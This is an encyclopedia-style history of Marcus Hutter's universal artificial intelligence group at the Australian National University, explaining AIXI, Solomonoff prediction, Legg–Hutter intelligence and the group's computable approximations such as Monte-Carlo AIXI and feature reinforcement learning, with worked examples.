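# The universal AI group at the Australian National University and the careers of its graduates

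## Universal artificial intelligence and the start of the group, 2000–2008

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of agents that act optimally in environments they do not know in advance. Marcus Hutter began it in 2000 at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano in Switzerland. In 2006 he moved to the Australian National University in Canberra, where he built a small group. For more than a decade, the group worked on the theory's open questions: whether a real computer could approximate its ideal agent, in what sense that agent learns, and what it would do if it could tamper with its own reward. Several members went on to DeepMind, the London company co-founded by Shane Legg, who had been Hutter's student in Lugano, and later to other laboratories.

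Hutter named the ideal agent AIXI. Its definition fits on one line, but no computer can run it. Most of its ingredients are older than Hutter's work: the loop of action and reward from reinforcement learning, Bayes' rule, and a measure of simplicity that Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov arrived at separately in the 1960s.

### The agent and its environment

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), builds the theory from an agent and an environment that exchange symbols. In each cycle, the agent sends an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r between 0 and 1. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far, a₁o₁r₁a₂o₂r₂.... A policy π maps each history to a probability for every possible next action. An environment μ maps the history and the latest action to a probability for every possible next observation and reward.

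In Legg's example, an agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, guessing "one" wins half the time and either other guess wins a quarter of the time, so an agent that knows the coins are fair always guesses "one". If the coins have a bias the agent doesn't know about, it has to count heads and adjust its guesses.

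The setting is general because it assumes little about the environment. The next observation may depend on the whole history, whereas most work in reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains all the agent needs to know about the future (the Markov property). The environment may also never return to an earlier state. It could be a chess opponent or, in principle, the readers an agent must please with a novel.

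The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible, but this aim is ambiguous until we specify how much later rewards count. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with one that explores for 90 cycles, earning 0.1 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle after that. If each cycle's reward counts for a fixed fraction α of the one before, the explorer earns more discounted reward in total only if α exceeds about 0.991. V(π, μ) denotes the expected total discounted reward of policy π in environment μ. Standard decision theory gives the best policy when μ is known, but the problem is harder when μ is unknown.

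### Bayes mixtures and the universal prior

A Bayesian who does not know the true environment keeps a list of candidates, gives each candidate ν a weight w(ν), and predicts with the weighted average:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

This average is the Bayes mixture. After data x arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to x, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Legg works through the example of a coin that is either fair, two-headed or two-tailed, with equal weights at the start. After four heads, the two-headed hypothesis has probability 16/17 and the fair one 1/17. The mixture then gives another head a probability of 33/34.

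Bayes' rule does not determine which candidates belong on the list or what weights they start with. Equal weights work for three coins but are impossible over an infinite list. Over a continuous range they are possible, but they depend on an arbitrary choice of variable. For example, a uniform prior over a coin's bias differs from a uniform prior over the square root of that bias, although the question is the same. Solomonoff included every environment that a computer could simulate and gave more weight to the simpler ones.

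Simplicity here is measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An endless string of 1s has very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. The digits of pi need a longer but still short program, perhaps ten times as long by Legg's reckoning. A typical string of a million coin flips needs a program about as long as the string. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because any universal machine can simulate any other, though that number turned out to matter a good deal for AIXI.

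To extend the measure from strings to environments, number all the candidates and take the complexity of an environment to be the length of the shortest program that prints its number. The size of the number itself would be a poor guide. The number 2 to the power 1000 is enormous and easy to describe, while a number whose binary form is a hundred random digits is far smaller and contains more information. The universal prior then gives environment ν the weight

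w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

which is the chance of producing its shortest program by flipping a coin for each bit.

A small example shows how the prior and the data trade off. Suppose there are only two environments, one with a shortest program of 3 bits and one with a shortest program of 5 bits. Their prior weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the simpler one. Then data arrive to which the simpler environment gives probability 1/8 and the more complex one gives probability 1. Multiplying prior by likelihood yields 1/64 and 1/32, so the odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of the more complex environment. Each of its two extra bits halved its prior weight, but it gave the data eight times the probability. The posterior weights are therefore 1/3 and 2/3. If the simpler environment gives the next symbol probability 1/2 and the more complex one gives it probability 1, the mixture gives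 it probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

Some programs print a few symbols and then compute for ever without printing another, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. An assignment of probabilities that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. The universal mixture ranges over semimeasures because a machine can list all of them, and the mixture is itself a semimeasure.

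The universal mixture is very good at pure prediction, where the agent's guesses have no effect on what comes next. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the true source μ is computable, the mixture's expected squared errors, added up over an infinite sequence of bits, never exceed (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 for each bit of the source's complexity. For a source that takes a thousand bits to describe, the total is less than 347. The proof relies on the fact that the mixture gives any data at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives them, because μ is one of the candidates in the mixture. This inequality limits how much worse the mixture can predict than μ, and Hutter and his students used it repeatedly.

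### The AIXI equation

Hutter's step was to do for acting what Solomonoff had done for predicting: take the formula for the best policy in a known environment and put the universal mixture where the known environment stood. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. In cycle k it takes the action

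aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the braces hold whatever each maximum or sum runs over.

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Here q is a program, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is the universal machine, which runs q on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum includes every program that would have produced exactly this history, past and imagined future, in response to these actions, and weights each by 2^(−ℓ(q)). A program that gets any past observation wrong drops out of the sum, and AIXI learns only through this elimination. The programs are deterministic, but the sum also covers random environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

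The term rₖ + … + rₘ, to the left of that sum, is the reward from now to the end of the agent's life. The agent plans using the alternating maxima and sums. Each sum averages over what the environment might send next, and each maximum picks the best action given everything seen up to that point. They have to alternate because the agent will know more when it makes its later choices than it knows now. The leading "arg max" returns the action with the highest value.

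The two environments from the update above show why the alternation matters. The simple one now has probability 1/3 and the complex one 2/3. Suppose the action "left" gives a reward of 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, "right" gives 0 in the simple environment and 0.6 in the complex one, and "safe" gives 0.45 in both. With one cycle remaining, "safe" is best, with an expected reward of 0.45 against 0.40 for "right" and 0.33 for "left". With two cycles remaining, playing safe twice gives 0.90. Going right first reveals which environment is real, and the agent can then take the best action there, for an expected total of 2/3 × 1.2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1.13. The agent therefore goes right. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it does so whenever the information raises its expected total reward enough.

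In *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter*, Hutter traces the AIXI model to a report he wrote in 2000, and Legg credits it to Hutter alone. Its origin is sometimes misreported, as in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Marcus Hutter*, which dates AIXI to 2002 and credits it jointly to Hutter, Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the group at IDSIA.

### What Hutter had proved by 2005

Hutter collected the theory in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Springer, 2005). By then he had tight error and loss bounds for Solomonoff prediction and had begun working on the much harder question of what guarantees are possible for an agent whose actions change what it observes.

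No theorem can show that AIXI, or any other agent that has to learn about its environment, will do as well in every environment as an agent that already knows it. Legg retells an example from Hutter's book in which the agent must first open one of two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful reward forever and the other to none, and the agent can't go back. An agent that knows the environment picks the right door, but one that has to learn can only guess, and an agent built to guess right would guess wrong if the doors were swapped.

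Hutter proved two weaker results. First, AIXI is Pareto optimal: no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. In a refinement of this result, any gains another agent makes in some environments are offset, in weighted terms, by its losses in the others. Legg acknowledges that the basic result establishes little, since many agents may be Pareto optimal at once and all of them might perform badly.

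The second, more substantial result concerns self-optimising agents. An agent is self-optimising in a class of environments if, in each of them, its expected future reward converges to that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter proved that if any agent is self-optimising in a class, then the agent that plans with a Bayes mixture over that class is too. The two-door world is not a counterexample, because no agent is self-optimising there. The theorem does not establish which classes have self-optimising agents, a question Hutter's book answered only in part. Legg's thesis supplied part of the remaining answer with a taxonomy. The classes that have such agents include sequence prediction and ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to where it was. Many other familiar problem types reduce to these.

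The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and for agents in general convergence can be very slow. Suppose an environment has N buttons, only one of which gives a reward. Describing the right button takes about log₂ N bits, so an environment with a million buttons has a complexity of only about 20 bits. For a source of that complexity, Solomonoff's bound limits a predictor's total squared error to about 7. But an agent with nothing to guide it will press about half a million wrong buttons on average. Errors in prediction grow at most in proportion to complexity, while errors in action can grow exponentially with it. Every agent has this problem, so it is not a fault in AIXI, but Legg still called the lack of speed guarantees a significant weakness of the theory.

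No one can run AIXI either, because finding the shortest program that fits the data requires knowing which shorter programs will eventually print the right output and which will run forever. Turing's halting problem rules out a general method for telling them apart. A search can only lower the estimate of K step by step, and can never show that it has reached the lowest value. Hutter described the fixed-lifetime version as "limit-computable", meaning that a computation can approach the answer, but there is no way to tell when it has reached it. Even if the mixture were already available, planning over 50 cycles, with two possible actions and two possible responses in each, would require comparing 4^50 futures, about 10^30.

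Hutter first adapted the theory to real machines with AIXItl, which limits the running time and length of the programs it considers. He proved that it was still optimal in a certain sense, but it was far too slow to be practical. As late as 2008, Legg wrote that no attempt to scale the theory down had produced a practical algorithm that the mainstream had adopted.

### Legg's thesis

Shane Legg was Hutter's doctoral student in Lugano, not in Canberra. He did nearly all the research at IDSIA over about four years, on two grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation. The University of Lugano accepted his thesis on 17 June 2008. Its title pages already list Hutter at the Australian National University. In the acknowledgements, Legg thanks the foundation and notes that many funders would not have backed such "blue-sky research".

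The thesis turns Hutter's construction round. Hutter had defined an agent and argued that it was as intelligent as an agent can be. Legg began with what people mean by intelligence, gathering what seemed to him the largest collection of definitions in existence, from psychologists, AI researchers and reference works. He boiled them down to one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then he wrote the sentence as a formula:

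Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This bound removes the need to choose a discount, because each environment defines its own balance between early and late reward. V(π, μ) measures how well the agent does in environment μ, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. The sum is now usually called Legg–Hutter intelligence.

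In the same two toy environments, of 3 and 5 bits, an agent that scores 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second earns 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.116. An agent that scores 0.5 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second earns 0.5/8 + 1/32 ≈ 0.094. Under this weighting, the first agent ranks higher, although the second has the higher average score.

Legg gives simple environments more weight because he thinks a sensible test should reward an agent for reasoning well, even where good reasoning happens to fail. In his example, a questioner lays out banknotes one by one and asks "Yes or no?" For twelve rounds, answering "yes" wins the note. Any intelligent player will therefore say "yes" in the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may survive. But averaged over all environments, with simple ones weighted more, the player who trusts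 simple patterns does better. Legg considers this preference for the simplest adequate explanation part of intelligence.

He also separates complexity from difficulty. A very complex environment may give full reward whatever the agent does, which would make it trivially easy. He still weights it by its complexity, because a prior expresses how likely an environment is, regardless of how hard it is.

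Because the weights in Υ are those of the universal mixture, Υ(π) equals the value of π in that mixture, and the version of AIXI built on the same mixture scores highest by construction. A sceptic can fairly object that this makes AIXI the best agent by definition. Legg replies that he derived the measure from ordinary definitions of intelligence and only afterwards observed which agent maximises it. How persuasive this is depends on whether these particular weights are as neutral a way to formalise "a wide range of environments" as they seem. A single environment of 100 bits can add at most 2^(−100) to any agent's score, so skill at one specific complicated task barely affects the result. Scores also depend on the choice of universal machine. The measure is also incomputable. Legg compares it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which nobody can check in full either, though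 statisticians routinely run useful tests for randomness.

The other result from the thesis that constrained later work in Canberra came from a paper Legg published in 2006. He proved that no computable theory of prediction can be as simple and as general as Solomonoff's. Legg says a colleague, Alexey Chernov, encouraged him to develop a few short proofs into that paper, and he calls it a turning point.

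The proof starts with any computable predictor, a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. Running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess produces a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. This sequence is still computable, because the program that generates it is just the predictor plus a few lines of code. No computable predictor can therefore learn all computable sequences. The sequence is also at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor, so a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

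The word "every" is essential, because a simple predictor can succeed on some complex sequences. A million random bits followed by only zeros is a highly complex sequence, but a trivial program that always guesses zero predicts it without error once the random bits end. The theorem shows that a predictor must itself be complex to predict the whole range of complex sequences.

The second step is an incompleteness argument in the style of Gödel. Suppose a formal system of mathematics could prove, for arbitrarily large n, that some particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. A short program could then search through all proofs in order and print the first such predictor it found. The program needs little more than the digits of n, so the predictor would have a complexity of roughly log n. But the theorem requires a complexity of about n, which is a contradiction when n is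 large. So beyond some n, predictors that learn every sequence up to complexity n exist, but the system cannot prove that any particular predictor does so.

The result rules out a computable learner that is both tiny and universal, which was sobering for the effort to scale AIXI down. But a program a few megabytes long is already complex enough to satisfy the bound for n in the tens of millions. Anyone approximating AIXI would still have to choose which kinds of structure to handle well and build that choice into the program.

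Legg ended the thesis by discussing whether super intelligent machines are possible, how people might develop them, and whether building them is a good idea, which was unusual for a computer science dissertation in 2008. Hutter records that the work on the intelligence measure won an award from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit then concerned with those questions.

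### The move to Canberra

According to his Lifeboat Foundation biography, Hutter left IDSIA in 2006 to become associate professor at the university's Research School of Information Sciences and Engineering and senior researcher at NICTA, Australia's national institute for information and communications technology. The biography is wrong about the origin of AIXI, as noted, but 2006 agrees with everything else on record. Hutter's own records don't date the move directly. His project list gives 2000–2006 as the years of the original AIXI work, and *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* lists IDSIA and NICTA among his former institutions without dates. In 2006 he also launched a prize, initially 50,000 euros, for compressing a 100-megabyte extract of Wikipedia, reasoning that a program that compresses well must predict well. He became a full professor in 2011.

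The group was never large. *Complete SiteMap of Marcus Hutter' HomePage* lists the posts Hutter had filled, which for the first years after the move were one postdoc in 2007 and another in 2009. In *Available Jobs and Student Projects*, Hutter described doctoral scholarships of around 30,000 dollars a year for three to four years, with fees waived, and warned that applicants from outside Australia would find one hard to get. In 2016 he advertised a two-year research fellowship at 90,000 to 100,000 Australian dollars. Money came from several places, including the Australian Research Council, which paid for part of the later work. One of its grants supported the 2024 textbook, according to *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*. Hiring stopped when Hutter joined DeepMind in 2019, although he kept an honorary chair in Canberra.

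Hutter recruited students through his teaching. He taught a course on reinforcement learning and planning in 2008 and one on the foundations of AI in 2010. The 2017 edition of his advanced course is the best documented, in Australian National University's *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence COMP4620/COMP8620* (2017). Students began with Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff prediction and went on to AIXI, and the set texts included Legg's thesis and Hutter's 2005 book. In the practical half, teams of five to eight each wrote a working approximation of AIXI that had to learn noughts and crosses, poker or Pac-Man without being told the rules. According to the course page, many considered this one of the hardest computer science courses at the university, and doing very well in it was in effect a condition of doing a project with Hutter.

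The people named on the group's papers had different ties to it. Tor Lattimore, Jan Leike, Tom Everitt, Sultan Javed Majeed, Elliot Catt and David Quarel were doctoral students in Canberra. Quarel and Catt wrote the 2024 textbook with Hutter, and Majeed tutored the 2017 course and ran its laboratory sessions. Peter Sunehag was a research fellow. John Aslanides and Suraj Narayanan Sasikumar wrote master's theses in Canberra. Michael Cohen worked with Hutter in Canberra and then did his doctorate at Oxford.

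Two of the group's most frequent co-authors, Joel Veness and Laurent Orseau, were never members. Veness took his doctorate at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Orseau worked in Paris, and his connection with Hutter's circle goes back to the Lugano years, since Legg thanks him in his 2008 thesis. Publication lists tend to obscure the distinction between members and outside collaborators. The list in ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus*, for example, includes a 2017 paper that Orseau wrote with Leike and Lattimore, two former doctoral students of the group.

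## Computable approximations of AIXI, from 2009

Legg noted in 2008 that AIXI had no practical version. About a year later, Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Hutter, William Uther and David Silver had an agent that ran on a workstation and could learn mazes, a small card game and a version of Pac-Man, starting with no knowledge of the rules. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) presented it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* as the first practical agent built from the theory. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper's final version in 2011.

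Veness's team replaced AIXI's weighted sum over all programs with context tree weighting, a prediction method from data compression. They replaced its exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method that Go programs already used. In the same period, Hutter began developing a different approach, feature reinforcement learning, which searches for a compact summary of the past and then applies standard algorithms to it.

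### Context trees in place of programs

Veness's agent encodes every action, observation and reward as bits and predicts each bit from the ones before it. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees. The agent follows a tree's branches by reading the most recent bits backwards until it reaches a leaf, which gives the probability that the next bit is a 1. In the paper's example, that probability is 0.3 after any string ending in 10. Some branches are longer than others, so the number of past bits that matter depends on what those bits are.

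Each leaf learns its probability by counting. If a leaf has seen a zeros and b ones, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator gives

P(next bit is 1) = (b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

as if half a zero and half a one had arrived before the data. Take the sequence 0, 1, 1. The first bit gets probability ½. The estimator has then seen a single zero, so it gives the next 1 a probability of ½ / 2 = ¼. With one of each on record, it gives the last 1 a probability of 1½ / 3 = ½. The whole sequence gets ½ × ¼ × ½ = 1/16. The order makes no difference: 1, 1, 0 gets ½ × ¾ × 1/6, which is also 1/16.

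The agent doesn't know which tree is right, so it averages over all of them up to some depth D. There are 2 trees of depth at most 1, 26 of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. Each tree has a short code, with a 1 for every branching point and a 0 for every leaf shallower than D. A tree whose code is L bits long has a prior weight of 2^(−L). This weight replaces the 2^(−K) in AIXI and also favours simple hypotheses, but a computer can calculate it.

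Adding up 458,330 terms for every bit would be slow, and the agent used depths of up to 96. Context tree weighting gets the exact total by applying one rule at each node of a single full tree:

P(node) = ½ × KT(bits seen at the node) + ½ × P(left child) × P(right child)

KT is the estimator's probability for all the bits that arrived in the node's context. The first half covers the trees that stop at the node, and the second half covers those that branch further. Nodes at the bottom of the tree cannot branch, so their P is KT.

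When D = 1, the rule averages two models, a single estimator that ignores the previous bit and a branching tree that keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. Suppose that after an initial 1 the agent sees 0, 1, 0, 1. The single estimator gives these four bits a probability of ½ × ¼ × ½ × ⅜ = 3/128. In the branching tree, the bits that followed a 1 were 0, 0 and the bits that followed a 0 were 1, 1. Each pair gets ½ × ¾ = ⅜, and the product is 9/64. The average of 3/128 and 9/64 is 21/256, and six sevenths of that total comes from the branching tree. The next bit follows a 1, and the probability that it is a 0 is ½ under the single estimator and 5/6 under the branching tree. Weighting these by one seventh and six sevenths, the agent expects the alternation to continue with probability 11/14, or about 0.79.

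Each new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf, so the computation per bit grows linearly with the tree's depth, even though the number of possible trees grows doubly exponentially with it.

An agent's predictions also need to depend on its actions. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter account of the work, adds the action's bits to the context but doesn't predict them, since the agent chooses them itself. The journal version also builds a separate tree for each bit of the observation and reward, so that the agent doesn't confuse one kind of bit with another. Using separate trees never hurt performance and sometimes improved it slightly.

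The approximation has a weaker form of Solomonoff's guarantee. If the environment depends in a fixed way on a fixed number of past cycles, and the trees are deep enough to cover them, the total expected squared error over n cycles grows no faster than log n. Solomonoff's total stays below a constant, but the average error per cycle goes to zero in both cases.

### Sampling in place of exhaustive planning

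To choose an action, the agent uses its learned model to simulate several hundred possible futures. Each run starts from the real history and alternates between picking an action and sampling an observation and a reward from the context trees, up to a fixed horizon of m cycles. The agent keeps a search tree of the simulated histories, with an average return at each node. When a run reaches a history that isn't in the tree, the agent finishes the run with random actions. It then updates the averages along the path with the run's total reward.

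Within the search tree, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

(average return) / (m × reward range) + C × √(log T / Tₐ)

where T counts the visits to this point in the tree, Tₐ counts the times the agent tried this action there, and C sets the taste for exploration. Suppose one action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 tries and another has 0.5 after 10. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, the scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the agent tries the second again. Poor actions get fewer and fewer visits, and the search goes deeper where rewards look good. With unlimited samples, the estimates converge to those of the exhaustive calculation.

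The context trees keep learning during a simulated run, as if the sampled bits had really arrived, and the program then undoes these updates in reverse order. Like AIXI, the agent can therefore choose an action to gain information.

In practice the information has to be useful within the horizon, and the horizons were short, from 2 cycles in the poker game to 12 in a grid world. The team therefore made the agent act at random some of the time. The chance of a random action started at 90 to 99.99 per cent, depending on the task, and fell as the agent gained experience.

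### The experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks, and in most of them the agent can't observe something it needs to know. In Tiger, gold lies behind one of two doors and a tiger behind the other. The agent gains 10 for opening the right door, loses 100 for opening the wrong one, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening gives the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. After one listen, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 on average. After two listens that agree, that door is right 97 per cent of the time and opening it gains about 6.7 on average, so the agent has to remember what it heard. In the 4×4 grid, the observations contain no information. The agent gains 1 for entering the bottom-right corner, is then moved to a random cell, and has to infer where it might be from its own moves.

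The rivals were U-Tree, a 1996 method that uses statistical tests to grow a single tree of distinctions, and Active-LZ, which builds on Lempel–Ziv compression. To score an agent, the team switched off exploration and averaged its reward over 5,000 cycles. Veness's agent matched or beat both rivals on the eight smaller tasks. For each task, the table gives the resources his agent needed to come close to the best possible score and the reward it earned. The last column is for a version that replaces tree search with a simpler planner, which averages over random futures after each possible first action.

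| Task | Cycles of experience | Imagined futures per decision | Seconds per decision | Reward per cycle | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
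| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agent's poker score of 1/18 is the highest average possible in its seat against an opponent who plays perfectly. But Kuhn poker uses only three cards, and the agent needed five million cycles to learn it. Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent must listen while sitting and then stand up before it can open a door. The team concluded that, on such modest tasks, an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

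The comparison with U-Tree deserves some caution. No public implementation existed, so the team wrote its own and had to choose many of the details, though it tuned the settings for each task. U-Tree's statistical tests made it slow, so the team settled for 50,000 cycles within two days of training. Active-LZ has to list every possible observation and reward in each cycle, which ruled it out for noughts and crosses.

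The ninth task, partially observable Pac-Man, was far larger, with about 10^60 underlying states. The agent moves through a 17×17 maze with four ghosts and sees only 16 bits, which encode the walls around it, any ghost or food in its line of sight, how close the food it can smell is, and whether a power pill is active. It loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. It gains 10 for eating a food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. Nobody knows the best policy, so the team checked whether the score kept rising with experience and search effort, and it did. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to hunt ghosts after eating a power pill, although the paper lists no reward for catching one. It also became erratic in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view.

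The corridor problem probably comes from the agent's short memory. One cycle of Pac-Man takes 26 bits (2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward), so a context of 96 bits reaches back fewer than four cycles. After a few steps down an empty corridor, every position looks the same to the agent.

The agent can't represent an environment in which something seen long ago still matters, unless later bits carry a trace of it. It also learns each context separately, so what it learns in one doesn't help in another, even if they differ by a single relevant bit. When the right tree is large, it can need a prohibitive amount of experience. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

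### Feature reinforcement learning

Veness's agent tries to predict every bit it will observe, including bits unrelated to reward. In *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008), Hutter sketched an alternative that discards most of the history. Efficient algorithms already existed for small Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, but a skilled designer still had to choose the states. Hutter set out to automate that choice in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009).

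A map Φ turns each history into a state. For chess against a fixed opponent, the current board is enough. For a moving object in classical physics, the last two positions will do. To compare maps on data the agent has already collected, Hutter defined a cost:

Cost(Φ) = CL(states, given actions) + CL(rewards, given states and actions) + CL(Φ)

CL stands for code length, the number of bits needed to write something down. A sequence of n symbols of m kinds takes about n × H + ½(m − 1) × log₂ n bits, where H is the entropy of the observed frequencies. The first term covers the sequence and the second covers the frequencies. Hutter applied the formula separately to the states that follow each state–action pair, and to the rewards for each transition.

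The terms in the cost function trade off against each other. With a single state, the state sequence takes no bits to encode, but any pattern in the rewards is lost, so they take many bits. If every history is its own state, no state ever repeats and the agent learns nothing from its counts. The cost function doesn't include the observations, so details of what the agent sees add to the cost only if Φ puts them into the state.

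In Hutter's own example, an agent observes fair coin flips, written 0 and 1, and receives a reward of twice the previous flip plus the current one. He used the last k flips as the state and left out the bits needed to describe Φ itself. Over 1,000 steps, his formulas give 2,015 bits for k = 0, 2,036 for k = 1, 1,096 for k = 2 and 1,279 for k = 3. The total is lowest at k = 2 because the reward depends on two flips. It is higher for k = 1 than for k = 0 because including one flip saves bits on the rewards but adds just as many for the state sequence. A search that lengthens its memory one step at a time could therefore stop too early. With only 16 steps of data, k = 0 gives the lowest total, at 38 bits against 40 for k = 2.

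The criterion turns a vague problem into an optimisation problem, but Hutter acknowledged that it used the minimum description length principle outside its usual setting. He called the framework a scaled-down, practical version of AIXI. It selects one model, whereas AIXI averages over all of them. To make the agent explore, he added an imaginary state with a very high reward that seems easier to reach through actions the agent has rarely tried.

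Phuong Nguyen and Peter Sunehag turned the proposal into a working program. Sunehag and Hutter had already proved consistency results on whether the criterion settles on a right map as data accumulate. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2011), Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter changed the criterion to find good maps with limited data. They gave the reward code nine times the weight of the state code and cut the penalty for each model parameter to a tenth. With these weights the criterion is no longer strictly a code length, but they argued that the difference fades as the data grow.

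Their maps were context trees, and they searched for the best one with ten copies of the program running at different "temperatures". Each copy splits or merges branches at random. The hotter the copy, the more often it accepts a change that worsens the tree's score. Neighbouring copies can swap trees, so a promising tree moves to a colder copy for refinement. The agent begins with 5,000 random actions, searches for a tree, and then learns the value of each action in each state with Q-learning, a standard method that corrects its estimates after every reward.

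On the 4×4 grid, it found a tree with 34 states and an optimal policy right after the random phase, while Active-LZ still hadn't found an optimal policy after 50,000 cycles. On Tiger, it found 39 states and matched Veness's agent from 10,000 cycles onwards. It learned to listen twice and open a door if the answers agreed. If they didn't, it listened a third time and followed the majority. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that, on tasks that need only a short memory, one well-chosen model could compete with an average over all context trees while using less time and storage.

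Mayank Daswani, working with Sunehag and Hutter, addressed the restriction to short memory by letting the trees contain loops, so that an agent could remember an early observation over a long gap. He also developed a criterion that scores a map by how well its states predict future reward directly, which removes the need to encode the state sequence.

### How many states are enough

Feature reinforcement learning looks for states that behave like a Markov decision process (MDP), but a complicated environment may have no small set of such states. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, showed that this requirement is stricter than necessary. If "left" is worth 4 and "right" is worth 7 after each of two different histories, an agent can treat both histories as the same state, even if one leads into a maze and the other into a card game. The merged states no longer obey the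 Markov property, but Hutter constructed an artificial MDP on them whose solution approximately solves the original problem.

This puts a limit on the number of states that holds for every environment, however complex. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each counts for a fraction γ of the one before, no action can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). Divide that range into bins of width δ, and put two histories into the same state if every action falls into the same bin for both. With |A| actions, the number of states is at most about

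(1 / (δ(1 − γ)))^|A|

For γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, there are 100 bins per action, which gives 10,000 states with two actions and 100 million with four. The bins must be narrower as γ approaches 1, because small errors in value accumulate over a longer future.

The bound assumes bounded rewards, a fixed discount and a small, finite set of actions. It also shows only that a suitable map exists. Sorting histories into bins requires their optimal values, which the agent is trying to learn. Hutter sketched a learning algorithm but left open whether the result would lead to better algorithms.

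Sultan Majeed took up the problem in his doctorate, and his thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), draws on a series of papers with Hutter. In one of these, *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they broke each action into a series of yes-or-no choices, so that 16 actions become four choices in a row. The agent then compares only two options at a time, and the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of actions instead of exponentially, but the planning horizon is longer. They had shown earlier that ordinary Q-learning can converge even when the states aren't Markov, provided that all histories in a state share the same optimal values. Hutter had suggested in 2014 that a result like this might explain why algorithms designed for Markov problems often work on other problems.

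### Deep reinforcement learning

By then, deep reinforcement learning had overtaken both routes. DeepMind's deep Q-network, published in *Nature* in 2015, learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels. Silver co-wrote the paper, as did Veness, who had moved to DeepMind. The network received the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. At 8 bits per pixel, a single image takes more than 56,000 bits, compared with the 96 bits of context in the Pac-Man experiment.

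Besides length, another difficulty was that a context tree treats two screens that differ in one relevant pixel as separate cases, with separate counts. A neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so what it learns from one screen carries over to new, similar screens. In Hutter's terms, DeepMind's designers chose a simple Φ by hand (the last four images), and the network learned the useful features within it.

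Unlike the deep Q-network, the Canberra methods came with convergence theorems. They could also learn a small maze from a few thousand cycles, whereas the network trained on about 38 days of play for each game. But a maze of a dozen cells is much simpler than a video game, and the methods never reached a scale at which a direct comparison would have meant much.

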